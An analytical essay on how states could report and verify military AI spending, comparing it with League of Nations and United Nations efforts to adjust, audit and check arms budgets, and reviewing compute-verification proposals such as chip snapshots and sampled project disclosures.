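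An analyst comparing AI budgets would have to adjust for differences in prices and salaries. Suppose two armies each use 10 million chip-hours a year and employ 100 engineers. The first pays 2.50 dollars per chip-hour and 300,000 dollars per engineer, for a total of 55 million dollars. The second pays 2 dollars and 60,000 dollars, for a total of 26 million. The first army appears to be doing twice as much work, but the work is identical and most of the gap comes from salaries. Electricity could account for part of the difference in chip prices. Running a chip that draws 1.4 kilowatts costs 7 cents an hour where a kilowatt-hour costs 5 cents, and 28 cents an hour where it costs 20 cents.

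Comparing one state's figures over time can be misleading, because its spending can fall while its armaments grow. A state that builds a fort reports heavy spending during construction and much less afterwards, even if it then adds guns. An army that spends 500 million dollars on a data centre and then 60 million a year to run it would report an 88 per cent cut just as it gained the computing power. The 1980 United Nations panel asked states how long their main equipment usually lasted, so that analysts could estimate what states still had from past spending. A form for AI would need the same question, because chips lose their value much faster than ships do.

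### Adjusting for prices and currencies

The League committee kept every figure in national currency, which avoided the exchange-rate problem. But if prices rose inside a country, it could buy fewer weapons within its spending limit than the treaty allowed, and if prices fell it could buy more. The members could not find an automatic correction. No existing price index tracked the cost of arms, and a special index would have missed changes in quality, chiefly in equipment still developing fast, such as aircraft.

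They therefore left the decision to people. The Conference was planning a Permanent Disarmament Commission, and the committee wanted a standing group of accounting and military experts inside it to judge each request. A state that wanted a higher limit would have to prove that both the wholesale and cost-of-living indices had changed appreciably, and that its arms had become seriously more expensive with no compensating savings elsewhere. Other states could ask the commission to lower a country's limit if its currency had gained purchasing power, but they would then have to supply the proof.

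The rule deliberately ignored small changes. In 1931–32 the British Army had saved about £500,000, or 1 per cent of its spending, through price changes that the indices did not clearly show. The committee accepted that its test would miss such cases. For the treaty's first years it also suggested a simpler method, which would let each state exceed its limit by a fixed percentage and explain afterwards how much of the excess came from prices. No method would work if a currency collapsed as the German mark did in 1923.

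Worbs, Barberis and the Japanese member, Ando, objected that approval might come long after prices had moved, and that the system would fail if several currencies moved sharply at once. Supporters of a ceiling replied that few states would apply for approval, because tax receipts lag behind rising prices and governments usually respond by holding their budgets at the same nominal figure. This is true of a government short of money, but a government determined to arm would apply every year.

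The committee's trouble with aircraft would be worse with chips. Suppose a treaty limits an army to 100 million dollars of rented computing a year. The price of a chip-hour rises from 2 dollars to 2.20, and the army asks for a limit 10 per cent higher. But the provider has also installed chips that are 1.5 times as fast, so 100 million dollars now buys 36 per cent more computing. One question on the League experts' checklist was whether an apparent rise in cost came from better quality, in which case the limit should stay the same. The army's request would fail that test, and a rival could ask the commission to lower the limit.

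A general price index would hide the change. The 1980 United Nations panel noted that SIPRI adjusted military spending for inflation using each country's consumer price index, which is reasonable for a budget made up largely of pay. If consumer prices had risen by 5 per cent in the same year, that index would make the army's computing budget appear to have shrunk by about 5 per cent. An AI report needs separate price corrections for staff and for computing, with the computing correction based on the price of a fixed amount of computing work.

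The panel also looked for a better measure than exchange rates, which reflect only the prices of goods that countries trade. A purchasing-power parity is the rate at which two currencies buy the same basket of goods, each in its own country. The panel converted several countries' military spending using both exchange rates and parities for their whole economies.

| Country and year | At exchange rates, billions of dollars | At purchasing-power parities, billions of dollars |
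|---|---|---|
| France, 1980 | 21.7 | 17.5 |
| Italy, 1980 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| West Germany, 1978 | 19.4 | 14.2 |
| Netherlands, 1978 | 4.5 | 3.2 |

Italy's spending was 32 per cent of France's by the first method and 42 per cent by the second. The panel thought military parities would be better still, since they could allow for conscripts' low pay and subsidised weapons. According to the United Nations, a further group of experts met six times between 1983 and 1985 and constructed military price indices and parities for the states that agreed to take part. The United Nations published the results in February 1986. Governments' comments followed in August in *Views of States on the study concerning the construction of military price* (1986).

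General purchasing power parities work badly for AI because chips trade at similar prices everywhere while engineers' pay varies. In the example of the two armies, suppose that a dollar buys twice as much in the second country. Doubling the second army's 26 million gives 52 million, which is close to the first army's 55 million only by coincidence, because doubling overstates its spending on chips and understates its spending on engineers. If each army employed 10 engineers instead of 100, the first would spend 28 million and the second 20.6 million. After doubling, the second would appear to spend almost 50% more than the first for the same work. An analyst should convert imported chips and rented computing at exchange rates and use parities only for pay and other local costs.

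### Accounts, auditors and questions

A correctly converted figure can still be false. The League committee planned to check figures mainly against each state's published accounts, with reconciliation tables to link the two. Accounts can show that money left a named fund in a given year and sometimes who received it. In the case of AI, accounts could show that a ministry paid a cloud company 40 million dollars, but not whether the ministry used the computing power to plan air strikes or process payroll.

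An audit gives an outsider's assurance that the accounts are genuine, so the auditor's independence matters a great deal. The committee found that auditors' independence varied between states. Ando accepted its conclusions only on condition that auditors would in future be independent everywhere, because one of the countries examined had no higher audit body independent of the government. Hägglöf, who was sitting in for the Swedish member, thought states should trust audited accounts that another government had officially published. He argued that studying the merits of every country's financial system would be very difficult and unnecessary.

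An account headed "ammunition" leaves little doubt about what the money was for. To establish the purpose of AI spending, an auditor would have to check the records of individual computing jobs as well as the invoice. Even then, the auditor could usually confirm only that staff had labelled similar jobs in the same way. If engineers had labelled every targeting experiment "image research", the records would be consistent but misleading.

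Somebody has to be able to ask about such labels. The permanent commission could have asked governments for further details, though it could not have compelled them to answer. The committee wanted the commission to use this right mainly when it suspected that a state had left defence spending out of its total, for instance by including it in a civil ministry's figure. The commission could then have asked for internal documents. It would have been less strict about the breakdown of the total, which no limit covered. A similar request would be useful when an army uses a shared government cloud, since only the government knows the army's share.

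The members did not expect to need secret papers to check a total. Requests for price adjustments were different because the proof might be in contracts and unpublished statistics. Most members would still have accepted governments' explanations, but Kissling of Switzerland and Lyon of Britain thought inspectors might, in exceptional cases, have to see the documents.

The Conference's draft rules also let a state that had been criticized invite the commission to investigate on its territory. The committee thought budget questions would rarely require such visits, and it wanted to forbid investigators from searching the accounts for something to investigate. Its members reasoned that because a state's accounts form a whole, an inquiry into one point could become a pretext for reading all of them.

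### Chips, power and buildings

Physical evidence is useful because it does not depend on what a state reports. The 1980 panel suggested comparing reported spending with other economic data and with what governments could learn by "national technical means", such as satellites. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors distinguished two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, only one of which was banned by a 1987 treaty. The inspectors did this without much disruption by measuring the neutrons that the warheads gave off.

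No instrument does the same for computing jobs. The physical evidence about AI concerns the machines.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and imports | How many chips a country has legally acquired | Smuggling, resale and chips rented abroad |
| Electricity use | Roughly how much equipment is running, and when | Whose jobs are running |
| Data centre sites | Size, expansion and sometimes a military owner | Users who connect from elsewhere |

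These records are most useful for finding gaps in what is reported. Suppose an army reports one site with 10,000 chips, which at 1.4 kilowatts each should draw about 14 megawatts, but the site draws 40. The difference would power about 18,600 more chips, and a commission could ask what they are. The army might answer that they belong to a civilian tenant, and the power records could not show whether that was true. Records of power use over time could help distinguish training from use, since a long training run keeps thousands of chips busy together while customers' requests rise and fall during the day. But they would not separate military chips from civilian ones, because an army both trains and uses models.

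In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) are more optimistic about verification for one kind of project. They argue that states could verify an agreement not to build superintelligence, an AI system that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. In their view, such a project would look very different from civilian AI and would be separate from the rest of the economy, and verification has worked in the past under those two conditions. They also assume that the project would need too much infrastructure to hide.

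Most military AI meets neither condition. An army that rents part of a commercial data centre shares chips and a power supply with the other tenants, and often uses the same models. The data centre's owner also depends on those tenants to stay in business. So monitoring could work well for a ban on one enormous project and still reveal little about an army's ordinary AI spending.

### What monitoring gives away

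Even where inspectors could learn more, governments may not let them. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) sets out the problem. A state will limit its arms only if it can be sure that its rival is doing the same. But the information that proves compliance can also help an enemy plan an attack, by revealing where the weapons are and how they work. An agreement therefore requires a level of monitoring that satisfies one side without endangering the other. The paper argues that often no such level exists, citing Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the superpowers in the Cold War.

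The League's delegates were in the second case, and the ban on searching a state's accounts was an attempt to manage the same trade-off. Spending totals were acceptable partly because they revealed so little. A state that knew its neighbour had spent 90 million on its navy would not learn from that how to attack its ships.

Compute looks promising by Coe and Vaynman's standard, because an inspector can count chips without opening any files. Software is harder to inspect, because an inspector who examined a targeting model closely enough to judge it might also learn how to defeat it. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons, which need large facilities, partly because it is digital.

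Counting chips also creates a security risk. Katzke and Futerman warn that a state might attack a rival's data centres or chip plants to stop it from reaching superintelligence first, and might hope to keep the war limited. A list of every military data centre and its size would help such a state choose targets. The risk is smaller for very large sites, which satellites can find anyway, than for small classified clusters. A government could report small sites as one combined figure and give their locations only to inspectors, though the protection would depend on how well the inspectors kept secrets.

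The harder problem is that a chip count doesn't show what the chips are being used for, which is what a rival worried about targeting software wants to know. The best evidence would be the job records, the training data and the model, but these are what an army would least like to reveal. Monitoring that is safe is therefore likely to show how much computing capacity a military programme has, but not its purpose.

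### Proposals for verifying compute

Researchers have looked for ways to let inspectors check a claim without seeing everything behind it. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a scheme for large training runs. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model being trained, for inspectors to retrieve later. The developer would keep a record of each training run and use it to prove which run had produced the snapshot. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could train a model on chips unknown to inspectors.

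Shavit proposed a design, parts of which depended on unsolved technical problems, including how to prove that a given record produced a given model. The method is also better at showing how much training a developer did than the purpose of that training. A model that recognises vehicles could be used to manage traffic or choose targets, and an inspector might need to see the training images to tell which.

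Dean and Larsen's proposal deals with purpose more directly. Companies would publish descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects, and an inspector could check a few of these in full and leave the rest confidential. If a company mislabelled 10 per cent of its compute, the sample would have about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one mislabelled project. But the inspector would have to recognise it, and Dean and Larsen's example uses an imaginary company.

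Trials of classification have gone further than trials of outside checking. Anthropic's figures for one week in July 2026 show that a large developer can sort its computing jobs by purpose. The American rule on rented chips makes suppliers responsible for knowing how much capacity their data-centre customers provide to restricted companies. Neither lets a foreign government confirm an army's figures. A test comparable to the League's would collect job records from several states and companies and give outsiders a year to ask questions about them.

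The outside auditors whom six companies promised to hire under the White House accord could begin checking reported figures on the civilian side. What they may examine depends largely on minimum standards for internal controls, which have not yet been set. If the standards treat the labelling of computing jobs as an internal control, an auditor could take a sample of jobs and compare each label with the work done. If the standards cover only security and safety procedures, a company could pass its audit without showing anyone how it uses its chips. The accord covers only companies, so it would not give the auditors access to the Pentagon's own clusters.

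### Whether unchecked reports are worth having

For now, most figures on military AI would go unchecked. They could still show a trend if the state always left out the same things. If a ministry spends $300 million on AI and reports $200 million, then spends $600 million the next year and reports $400 million, readers will underestimate the spending but see correctly that it has doubled. But if the ministry moves the additional $300 million to a civilian agency, it can report $200 million in both years, and neighbouring states will not see the increase.

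Arms spending reports can be useful to outside researchers even when they are incomplete. SIPRI, for example, starts from China's official budget to produce its own, higher estimate. In 1933, Strong, the United States member of the League of Nations committee, rejected limits on spending as impracticable but thought that published figures could show useful trends.

There is less evidence that such reports make anyone feel safer. The three largest spenders were missing from the United Nations' 2025 collection. Reports also cannot reassure governments that don't read them, and only 7 per cent of officials polled about biological weapons returns regularly read those of other countries.

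Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for a treaty on military AI, and point to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness instead of agreed limits. Unchecked spending reports could serve that purpose, but they could not support a ceiling, because the states most tempted to exceed it would be reporting their own spending. The reports would be more useful if the form asked for chip-hours and sites as well as money. A government that under-reported would then have to keep several figures consistent with one another, and with import and electricity records that other states can collect.
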